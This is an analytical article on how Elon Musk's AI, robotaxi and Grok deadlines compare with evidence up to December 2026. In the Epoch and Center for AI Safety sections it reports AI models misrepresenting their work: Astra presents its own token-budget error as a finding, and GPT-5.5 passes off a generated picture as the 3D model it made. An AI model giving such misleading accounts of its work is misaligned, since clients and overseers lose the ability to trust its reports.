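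The best AI of December 2025 was better than nearly everyone at some things and worse than nearly everyone at others, and there was no one it beat at everything. A defender of the forecast could instead add up abilities, and could probably draw up a long list of tasks on which GPT-5.2 had a higher total than anyone alive. But the list would have to leave out working a computer by sight, noticing that a delivery is incomplete, everything done with hands, and playing an unfamiliar game in real time. As late as July 2026, the Center for AI Safety still listed playtesting such games as work AI couldn't do. A list with those omissions is too narrow to support the claim that AI was "smarter than any single human".

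Musk did not define AGI when he forecast it for "Next year" in May 2024. Under the loosest definition he has used, the one in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that forecast was too late, because he had already alleged in the lawsuit that GPT-4 was AGI.

Musk also gave Tangen a slightly later deadline, "within two years", which expired on 8 April 2026. In court testimony later that month, he put the event in 2027, so by his own account this forecast was wrong too.

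### The bets Musk didn't take

The day after the Tangen interview, Marcus published an open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus had offered on X to bet $1 million that AI superior to the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025. Within moments, Damion Hankejh, an investor who runs ingk.com, offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Marcus ended the letter by asking Musk whether he would take the bet.

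A few days later, Marcus said he took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. He therefore thought that he and Hankejh would win the bet by pointing to one intellectual task that the best people could do and AI couldn't.

He also listed fourteen things he doubted AI would do in time. Eleven were things he said ordinary people do, such as following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, making breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The other three were a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy discovery.

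Half of that list has little to do with the bet. Seven items, including riding a mountain bike through a forest and looking after children, need a vehicle or a body, and few people would call them intellectual work. Musk could reasonably have asked Marcus to remove them. He could also have objected that the bet set a harder target than "smarter than any one human", although his own definition of AGI in the same interview was nearly as demanding.

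Marcus heard nothing from Musk about the bet, and Musk's representatives did not reply when the Wall Street Journal asked about it. In a prediction market that one of Marcus's readers had set up, 93 per cent expected Musk not to accept.

Musk would have lost the bet with Marcus and Hankejh, who would have needed only one project that a person could do on a computer and AI could not. Freelancers had finished every project in the Remote Labor Index, including many that required only a computer, and AI could do only a few of them.

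Musk's silence is weaker evidence than the result. Even $10 million is a small sum for him, and he may have seen no reason to give a critic publicity. His silence would mean more if Marcus had offered complete terms, with a judge and a procedure for disputes. Marcus set better terms at the end of 2024 in his bet with Miles Brundage about AI at the end of 2027. According to Marcus's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the judges in that bet may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They are to ask whether AI could do a task at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so AI doesn't lose merely because nobody tried the task.

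### Was the forecast right but early?

Musk's supporters could accept all of this and still argue that he was right about AI's direction and wrong only about the timing, and some of the evidence supports them. The share of GDPval comparisons that OpenAI's best model won or tied rose from 38.8 per cent for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from Chollet's ARC Prize, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent, against 17.6 per cent for GPT-5.1.

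When AI improves this fast, a forecaster can greatly overestimate its ability and still be only slightly wrong about dates. METR estimated that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can handle, had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a forecaster who overestimated this length tenfold would be wrong by only about 14 months (131 × log₂ 10 ≈ 435 days).

That calculation works only for the kind of task METR uses. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the freelance projects and found that AI's success rate didn't fall as the projects got longer, so there was no horizon to extrapolate. Even for software, equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.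 The advance of 2025 was therefore more impressive than the multiple suggests, but the next tenfold increase could take longer than the last.

The trend at the time did not point to 2025 either. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, while Musk expected AI to be smarter than any person, at whatever that person did, by December.

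Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 missed forecasts by 30 people, six of them by Musk, and describes all but two as too optimistic about the date rather than wrong about the direction. This is a weaker defence than it seems, because any list of deadlines that passed without the event will consist almost entirely of optimists. Musk also gets little credit for the direction, because hardly anyone disputed it. Marcus's bet, for example, was about whether AI would surpass the smartest people by a particular date, so he could win it even in a year of rapid progress.

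To show that Musk was only early, his supporters would have to choose a test in advance, and AI would have to pass it. They would also have to set a cutoff date, because without one, any forecast that something will happen can be called "only early" indefinitely. Finally, Musk's error would have to be smaller than other people's.

If AI passed such a test at the end of 2027, the forecast Musk gave Tangen would have been two years too early, with a wait of 3.7 years instead of the 1.7 he predicted. His 2020 forecast would be proportionally closer, with a wait of about seven and a half years instead of five. Musk would deserve credit because both would be far closer than the 2061 average from the 2016 survey of researchers, though that average was for machines that were also cheaper than people. But his 2017 forecast, whose range began in 2030, would be about as close as the one he gave Tangen.

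## The deadlines from late 2026 to 2028 and the evidence so far

Musk's DealBook forecast reached its deadline on 29 November 2026. By then AI had produced major results in mathematics and theoretical physics, but nobody had shown that it could write a novel comparable to JK Rowling's. His Davos, digital-work and all-fields forecasts were still open in the first week of December.

| Deadline | Forecast | Standing in early December 2026 | What still has to happen |
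|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2026 | AI smarter than the smartest human at anything (DealBook) | Missed, though AI at least partly met two of Musk's three examples | The deadline has passed |
| 31 December 2026 | AI might be smarter than any human (Davos) | Open, with less than four weeks left | AI must match capable people at judgement and at catching its own mistakes |
| 31 December 2027 | AI smarter than any human, "no later than next year" (Davos) | Open | The same |
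| 31 December 2027 | Anything digital at a superhuman level | Open; true of some mathematics, far off in design and writing | AI must beat experts at all computer work |
| 31 December 2027, or 2028 at the latest | AI beats all fields | Open; AI is closest in mathematics | AI must also direct experiments and choose problems well, and perhaps do physical work |

### The DealBook examples: a novel, physics and new technology

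The forecast about the novel is the one that clearly failed. Three days before the deadline, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. This is one reader's opinion, but he is not sceptical about AI's progress in general.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests part of the reason. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the research, but the first version was a fifteen-week course website with tests, which he called "accurate and joyless", and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable identified none of these problems itself, though it fixed each one in minutes once Mollick pointed it out. Human novelists have editors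 too, so needing one shouldn't disqualify a machine, but a machine that can't identify a dull chapter will need a great deal of editing.

AI did much better in physics. In November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Linford (2026) noted in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof. Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. One concerned the Hawking–Page transition, in which hot radiation turns into a black hole.

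Two other results from November are harder to score. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes work by the physicist Nathaniel Craig and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on defining the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a grid of points. Craig supplied a strategy and Astra led the detailed proof work. Craig called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Ten days later Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at both Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page quantum theory of gravity developed with Astra. Physicists are still arguing about the theory. Even if it is right, it covers only empty space, so headlines asking whether Astra had found a theory of everything were premature.

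Even without the gravity paper, AI has made discoveries in physics, as Musk predicted, though all of them are theoretical. None involves particles or forces that existing theories don't include, which is what physicists often mean by "new physics", but Musk didn't set that condition.

For new technology, the best example is probably protein design. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI showed its general-purpose models designing proteins to attach to chosen targets, which specialised biology models usually do. Lab tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That rate can be useful because a laboratory can make many designs and keep the ones that bind. But specialised models helped to supply sequences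 and choose candidates, and a protein that binds still needs much more development before it could become a medicine.

In a smaller case described by Mollick, Fable 5.2 turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console with six games from a single prompt, although he knew of no public instructions for doing so. If any invention counts, AI has met Musk's example as well. It probably hasn't if Musk meant something on the scale of the rocket engines and batteries he had complained about in July 2023.

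The forecast missed, though it came much closer than those due in 2025. Physics alone would be enough if Musk's "or" is taken literally, but his examples illustrated an AI smarter than the smartest human at anything, and an AI that can't match a good novelist doesn't fit that description.

### Smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or 2027

The autumn's results in mathematics are the best argument that Musk's Davos forecast has already come true. Levent Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks. Their proof was roughly 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. VentureBeat reported that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day. A later version has only 76,000 lines.

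Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers, dated 4 December, in which the model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main result.

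Ordinary mathematics tests have become too easy to show how good AI is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Nine months earlier GPT-5.2 had scored 14.6 per cent on that tier, although the problems have since been revised.

The case that AI is smarter than any human is much weaker if overall competence counts. In the autumn of 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results by the standards it applies to employees.

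*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models may have met the easier standards and missed the harder ones, so the 65 per cent doesn't mean that AI is two thirds of the way to doing the job.

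Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so in 22 per cent of the runs the models couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful junior researcher might also set the budget too low, but would probably wonder why so many answers were missing.

Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested those two and four others, and none met the employee standard. As with the freelance projects, no single person has to be good at all 11 tasks, but each is one that some ordinary employee could do. The models often made errors of common sense.

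METR found a similar weakness in judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), included more open-ended tasks than its earlier tests. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check a proof but difficult when the task is to choose a research idea worth a year of work.

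Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Being smarter than any human is a much higher standard. If even a sympathetic user thinks AI hasn't quite met the lower standard, it is unlikely to meet the higher one by the end of 2026. Missing that date wouldn't count for much against Musk, because he set the end of 2027 as his limit.

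### Everything digital by the end of 2027

Musk's digital-work forecast needs AI to surpass experts at everything people do on a computer, including design, film editing and accounts. Freelance work is a good place to look for the gaps. Claude Fable 5's 15.8 per cent on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026 was nearly double the 8.3 per cent of Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, but it still left five projects in six undone. (Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models came out later.)

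The Center for AI Safety showed some of the work. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than older models had, but the prongs were crude on closer inspection. GPT-5.5 made a misshapen 3D model of a new bathroom. The attractive picture it delivered was supposed to show that model but came from an image generator, so a client who checked only the picture would have missed the problem.

AI was also poor at checking such work. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 per cent. Checking the work properly is hard for AI because it requires opening the files in professional software and using that software well, which is also where the agents are weakest.

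How quickly could AI close the gap? One rough way to find out is to extrapolate the odds of success, which can keep multiplying without ever taking the percentage past 100. The best agent's 2.5 per cent in October 2025 was odds of about 1 to 39, or 0.026. Fable 5's 15.8 per cent nine months later was odds of about 0.188, so the odds had improved 7.3-fold. If they keep improving at that pace, the time from July 2026 until AI completes a share *p* of the projects is

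months = 9 × ln[(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ÷ 0.188] ÷ ln 7.3

By this calculation, reaching 90 per cent would take about 17½ months, until the end of 2027, and 99 per cent about 28 months, until November 2028. Musk's deadline is therefore less absurd than it looks from the 15.8 per cent figure.

Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, however, and some of the rise came from a better set-up. Each agent got up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise its drafts. The Center for AI Safety's standard is also only that the work is as good as one paid freelancer's, so an AI could pass every project without being superhuman at any of them.

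Tests of office work also show progress but not how much is left. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted. In November, it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra, which is hard to interpret without the score itself.

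The same article has a more useful figure on reliability. In a test of analysts' work with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once. An analyst whose answers may change from one day to the next is much harder for an employer to work with than a slow one.

AI is further behind on the hardest professional work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in 11 domains, including chip design, law, finance and materials science, and the best model scored 12 per cent. They built the test to be difficult for the strongest models, so the score is weak evidence of how AI would perform in a typical office. But Musk said "anything digital", which includes chip design.

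Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* provides the most direct evidence that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. It uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own researchers' use of AI. AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is generous, because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests were roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times longer) and six hours for Google (41 times longer).

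Part of this discrepancy arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work. He also found that the length of tasks OpenAI's AI could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

The strongest argument for Musk's forecast is that AI has started to speed up AI research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the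 acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this point.

If the doubled pace holds, the 13 months left until the end of 2027 will bring roughly 26 months of progress at the earlier pace. Naam doubts that AI caused so much of the acceleration. He argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending explains much of the acceleration. The cause matters less for Musk's deadline than whether the pace lasts. Spending can't keep growing faster forever, but better AI might keep producing better AI.

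A small experiment supports the idea that each generation of models helps researchers more than the last. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. But a computer can measure a script's running time. The experiment did not test whether AI would also have helped participants decide which script was worth improving, which takes judgement, and weak judgement was the main thing holding AI back in Epoch's tasks.

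The digital-work forecast looks more likely to fail than to succeed, because "anything" allows no exceptions and AI would have to exceed professional standards in the kinds of work where it currently can't judge the quality of its own output.

### All fields by the end of 2027 or 2028

The sciences in Chollet's thread are a reasonable place to start.

One of the most impressive comparisons between AI and people comes from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83 per cent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while physicians with reference materials were right in 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored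 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

MAI-DxO clearly beat those doctors at diagnosis. But the hard cases would normally go to specialists, and a doctor's work also includes examining patients, operating on them, and persuading them to take their pills. To beat the field of medicine, AI would have to outdo specialists too, and at more than diagnosis.

Biology and chemistry depend on experiments, which Alexandr Wang named as one of the remaining obstacles after the Riemann proof (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). For example, nobody could tell which of OpenAI's protein designs would bind until a laboratory had made and tested them, and most didn't. More intelligence would presumably raise the 11 per cent success rate, but it wouldn't make cells grow faster. The time experiments take is a particular problem for a forecast with a deadline 13 or 25 months away.

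Archaeology requires physical work, or at least directing the people who do it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had general-purpose language models attempt ten tasks by controlling a simulated humanoid robot. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). That is remarkable for a model built mainly to work with text, but nobody would accept a 39% failure rate from a person on a dig. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 has controlled real robots well enough to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap.

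Workplace robots are further behind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus in the summer of 2026 that no humanoid robot in use was close to even 1 per cent as productive as a person. If "all fields" includes plumbing and surgery, this low productivity alone would probably make the forecast wrong for 2027, and very likely for 2028.

Mathematics is the field AI is closest to having beaten, and it needs no laboratories or robots. People still contribute, mostly by choosing the problems. Alpöge, for example, decided to work on the hypothesis that Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. According to VentureBeat, human researchers still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the machines' results.

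This human part may be smaller than it sounds. Some of November's solutions to open problems in combinatorics came from a 16-year-old student who ran her own AI system on a laptop. Choosing from a list of famous unsolved problems takes little expertise when AI does the rest. Adding a good problem to the list is much harder, and mathematicians value people who can do it. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. Turning a direction into work that can be carried out may be easier in mathematics, so AI could take over choosing problems there first.

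Musk is no longer alone in naming dates this close. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told an NDTV summit in October 2026 that superintelligent AI could be a year to 18 months away, or between October 2027 and April 2028. He also said that AI was already superhuman in some fields but struggled with tasks that people find easy. To beat *all* fields, AI would have to become more consistent across tasks as well as more capable, and so far its capability has improved much faster than its consistency.

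### The ten tasks set by Marcus and Brundage

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage falls due on 31 December 2027, as does Musk's digital-work forecast. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, so all ten tasks in the bet are digital. If AI can do anything digital at a superhuman level by then, it should pass all ten, and failing even one would be strong evidence against Musk's forecast.

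Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years, wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. The tasks mustn't need ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Both men pledged to give their money to charity whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. If the winner kept the money, Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent confident to accept those odds (20,000 ÷ 22,000).

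By early January 2025, 54 people had answered the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting site Metaculus. They put Brundage's chance of winning at 17 per cent.

On 2 September 2026 Marcus thought AI had managed approximately none of the tasks. That count is now too low.

| Task | Can AI do it in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Unclear |
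| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably |
| Write engaging obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | Unclear; the facts are easier than the prose |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partly; not real-time games, as of July |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Perhaps |
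| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help | No |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help | No |
| Make Nobel-quality, paradigm-shifting discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable |
| Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Almost certainly |

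The evidence has changed most for the last row, the mathematics task. Under the terms Marcus and Brundage later softened, AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, all of which build on results already in formal libraries. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. A month later Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its agents had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. People directed both projects, but the bet doesn't forbid that for this task. Someone would still have to test AI on the 20 papers, but it would be surprising if it failed.

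The Riemann proof is more relevant to the discovery task, whose terms do limit human help, but a strict judge could reject it because of Alpöge's part in it. OpenAI's work on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture may be a better candidate. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but "Nobel-caliber" presumably refers to the size of the achievement. "Paradigm-shifting" is a harder requirement to meet, because settling an old question, even a famous one, needn't change how anyone thinks. Judges would disagree about whether these proofs qualify.

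Results on games can depend heavily on the set-up. Mantell and Stewart reported that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. But the game isn't new, and a model may well have read advice on how to play it. ARC-AGI-3, from Chollet's ARC Prize, is a better test because it consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for its provider's models, according to EconoTimes. The bet allows for tailoring, so the higher score is probably the relevant one. Real-time games, which the Center for AI Safety still listed as out of reach in July, are the bigger obstacle to meeting the "almost any" requirement.

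A legal brief benchmark made with the legal AI company Harvey gives a score of zero to any work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. IBTimes UK reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. This is encouraging for Brundage but not conclusive, because the pass rate could still be low.

The code task is the hardest to score because no test can show that an ordinary program of 10,000 lines has no bugs, and the word "reliably" makes scoring harder still. In one sense Claude has already met the task many times over, since Lean accepted all 76,000 lines of the shorter Riemann proof. But Lean can check a proof completely, and a proof isn't the kind of program that a non-expert orders.

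Mollick's Auden website is again the best evidence on reading and writing. Fable worked through a large body of literature and scholarship without major errors, which suggests that it could answer questions about a new novel. It also explained confidently why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had written about it, but a human student might do the same and would probably still pass Marcus's test. Obituaries have to be engaging as well as accurate, and Fable needed the most help with making its writing engaging.

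A strict judge today might count one or two of the ten tasks as done, and a generous one perhaps five. Brundage needs eight. If AI can write neither a Pulitzer-quality book nor an Oscar-quality screenplay by the end of 2027, it will have to do all eight of the other tasks for him to win. He could then lose the bet because AI's obituaries are dull, even if it has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

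## Musk's deadlines for self-driving cars and for Grok

Musk has also set deadlines for his own companies' products for more than a decade. These are easier to check than his forecasts about AI in general, because it is clear whether a car still needs a person to supervise it and whether a company has released a model. His record on them is a starting point for judging the dates of 2027 and 2028.

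### Self-driving promises from 2015 to 2023

In December 2015 Musk told Fortune that Tesla would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In October 2016 he said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive itself from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York "without the need for a single touch, including the charger". Tesla missed that deadline. In February 2018 he said the drive could happen in "three months, six months at the outside", and Tesla missed those dates too.

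Musk made his best-known promise on 22 April 2019, when he said, "Next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". These self-driving taxis would be customers' own cars, lent out to carry passengers, according to Axios' *Tesla says it will roll out robotaxis in U.S. next year* (2019). He also said that the cars Tesla was already building had "everything necessary for full self driving" and needed only better software. At the end of 2020, Tesla had no robotaxis.

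Musk at different times named every year from 2017 to 2023 as the one by which Tesla's cars would drive themselves, though his wording varied. In July 2023 he said of his latest forecast, which also proved wrong, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

### The Austin service

In October 2024 Musk said he expected unsupervised driving, in which nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, to start in Texas and California in 2025. In January 2025 he promised a paid unsupervised service in Austin that June. Tesla opened the service on 22 June, but a safety monitor with an emergency stop button sat in the front passenger seat of every car.

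Tesla began offering rides without safety monitors on 22 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The Texas half of the October 2024 forecast came true three weeks late, though only in "a few" cars. In March, Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* (2026) cited a tracking site that had never found more than eight such cars and only four recently.

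The California half of the forecast has not come true. Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a safety driver because of the state's permitting rules. Those rules do allow driverless taxis, which Google's sister company Waymo has run in San Francisco for years.

In July 2025 Musk also said the robotaxi service would probably reach half of the American population by the end of that year. When the year ended, the robotaxis were still confined to Austin, apart from the Bay Area cars with human drivers (Jacobs, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*).

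The service grew quickly in the second half of 2026. Tesla had 42 vehicles on Texas's public register of automated vehicles in late May (Teslarati, *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip*, 2026) and 1,556 by 25 November (Tesla Mag, *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*, 2026). The next day it added 285 Cybercabs, its two-seat taxis with no steering wheel or pedals, bringing the total to about 1,840. But a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs.

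By then Tesla was running taxis without monitors in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. They covered 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by September.

Tesla now has a driverless taxi service, but its Texas fleet is less than 0.2 per cent of the million cars Musk promised for 2020. In April 2025 he also predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026, which ends in less than four weeks.

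Even the cars without monitors get some human help. The Tesla critic Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports. Occasional remote help is much less than a monitor in every car, but it isn't the "complete autonomy" Musk forecast in 2015.

The safety evidence is mixed. Between July and November 2025, Tesla's taxis had nine reported crashes in about 500,000 miles with monitors aboard. Jacobs wrote that human drivers average roughly one police-reported crash over that distance, or two or three crashes if unreported ones are included. Tesla reported no injuries in the 3.1 million miles its taxis drove without monitors, and estimated that human drivers would have caused about nine injury crashes over that distance. This is encouraging, but the comparison is Tesla's own, and federal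 regulators are examining reports that the taxis sped near schools.

### The drift of the self-driving dates

Musk's dates for full autonomy can be compared in the same way as his AI forecasts. In December 2015 he expected it by December 2017. In July 2023 he expected it by the end of that year, so the date had moved about six years in a little over seven and a half:

drift = 6.0 ÷ 7.6 ≈ 0.8

A better comparison uses Musk's promise that owners could add their own cars to the robotaxi network, because what he promised has hardly changed since 2019. In July 2025 he said it would happen in 2026 (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own*). He used the word "confidently" but also admitted that Tesla hadn't "really thought hard about that", according to Notebookcheck. In October 2026 Tesla said it expected to add the first customers' cars around the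 second quarter of 2027 (ABC Color, 2026, *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos*).

| Event | Forecasts compared | Years between | Years the date moved | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | December 2015 and July 2023 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Coast-to-coast drive | October 2016 and February 2018 | 1.3 | 0.35 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Owners' cars in the network | April 2019 and July 2025 | 6.25 | 6.0 | 0.96 |
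| Owners' cars in the network | July 2025 and October 2026 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The 0.96 is almost the same as the 0.97 for Musk's best guesses about when AI would be smarter than any one human. For six years, Musk kept predicting that owners would be able to rent out their cars in about a year and a half.

The 0.4 in the last row doesn't necessarily mean that the event is close. The drift for the coast-to-coast drive was equally low, and Tesla missed the new dates for that drive too.

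### Deadlines that Musk met, beat or nearly met

Lists of Musk's predictions tend to focus on failures, so a success rate calculated from them would be far too low. The Information ended 2025 with an article on his unmet promises about robots, robotaxis and AI models. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years* acknowledged that some of his ideas had worked out, mostly at SpaceX, but set out to collect those that hadn't.

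The best counterexample is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. In May 2024 Musk reportedly told investors that it would be running by the autumn of 2025. xAI had it running by September 2024, about a year early, after 122 days of work.

Tesla has also kept to its main dates for the Cybercab. In October 2024 Musk expected production in 2026, while admitting that he tended "to be a little optimistic with time frames". Tesla began continuous production in April 2026 and put the car into public service in Austin in September, which Jewiss (2026) described as on schedule in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*. Musk had also promised a price below $30,000. Tesla charges $29,990, but the car can't move without a subscription that costs another $299 a month (IBTimes Australia, *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab*, 2026).

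Musk met a smaller deadline in June 2025. He had said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by 28 June. By his account, one did so on time, covering about 15 miles with nobody aboard.

At the unveiling of Tesla's electric lorry, the Semi, in November 2017, Musk predicted that production would start in 2019. It started in October 2022, nearly three years late.

Most of these successes, including the enormous Colossus project, involved building something engineers already knew how to build. The promises Musk missed by years usually depended on software doing something no software had done before. The self-driven delivery is only a partial exception, since it was one trip on a chosen route. The "beat all fields" forecast is like the missed promises because it depends on AI gaining abilities it doesn't yet have.

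### Release dates for Grok

Musk's dates for new Grok models are only months or weeks away when he gives them, so they should be easier to meet.

| Model | Date Musk gave | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | End of 2024 | 17 February 2025 |
| Grok 4 | Just after 4 July 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| Grok 5 | End of 2025, then the first quarter of 2026 | Not released by early December 2026 |

Grok 3 was about seven weeks late. Grok 4 was on time, but Musk had announced the date less than two weeks earlier. When he presented it, he called it "the smartest AI in the world" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

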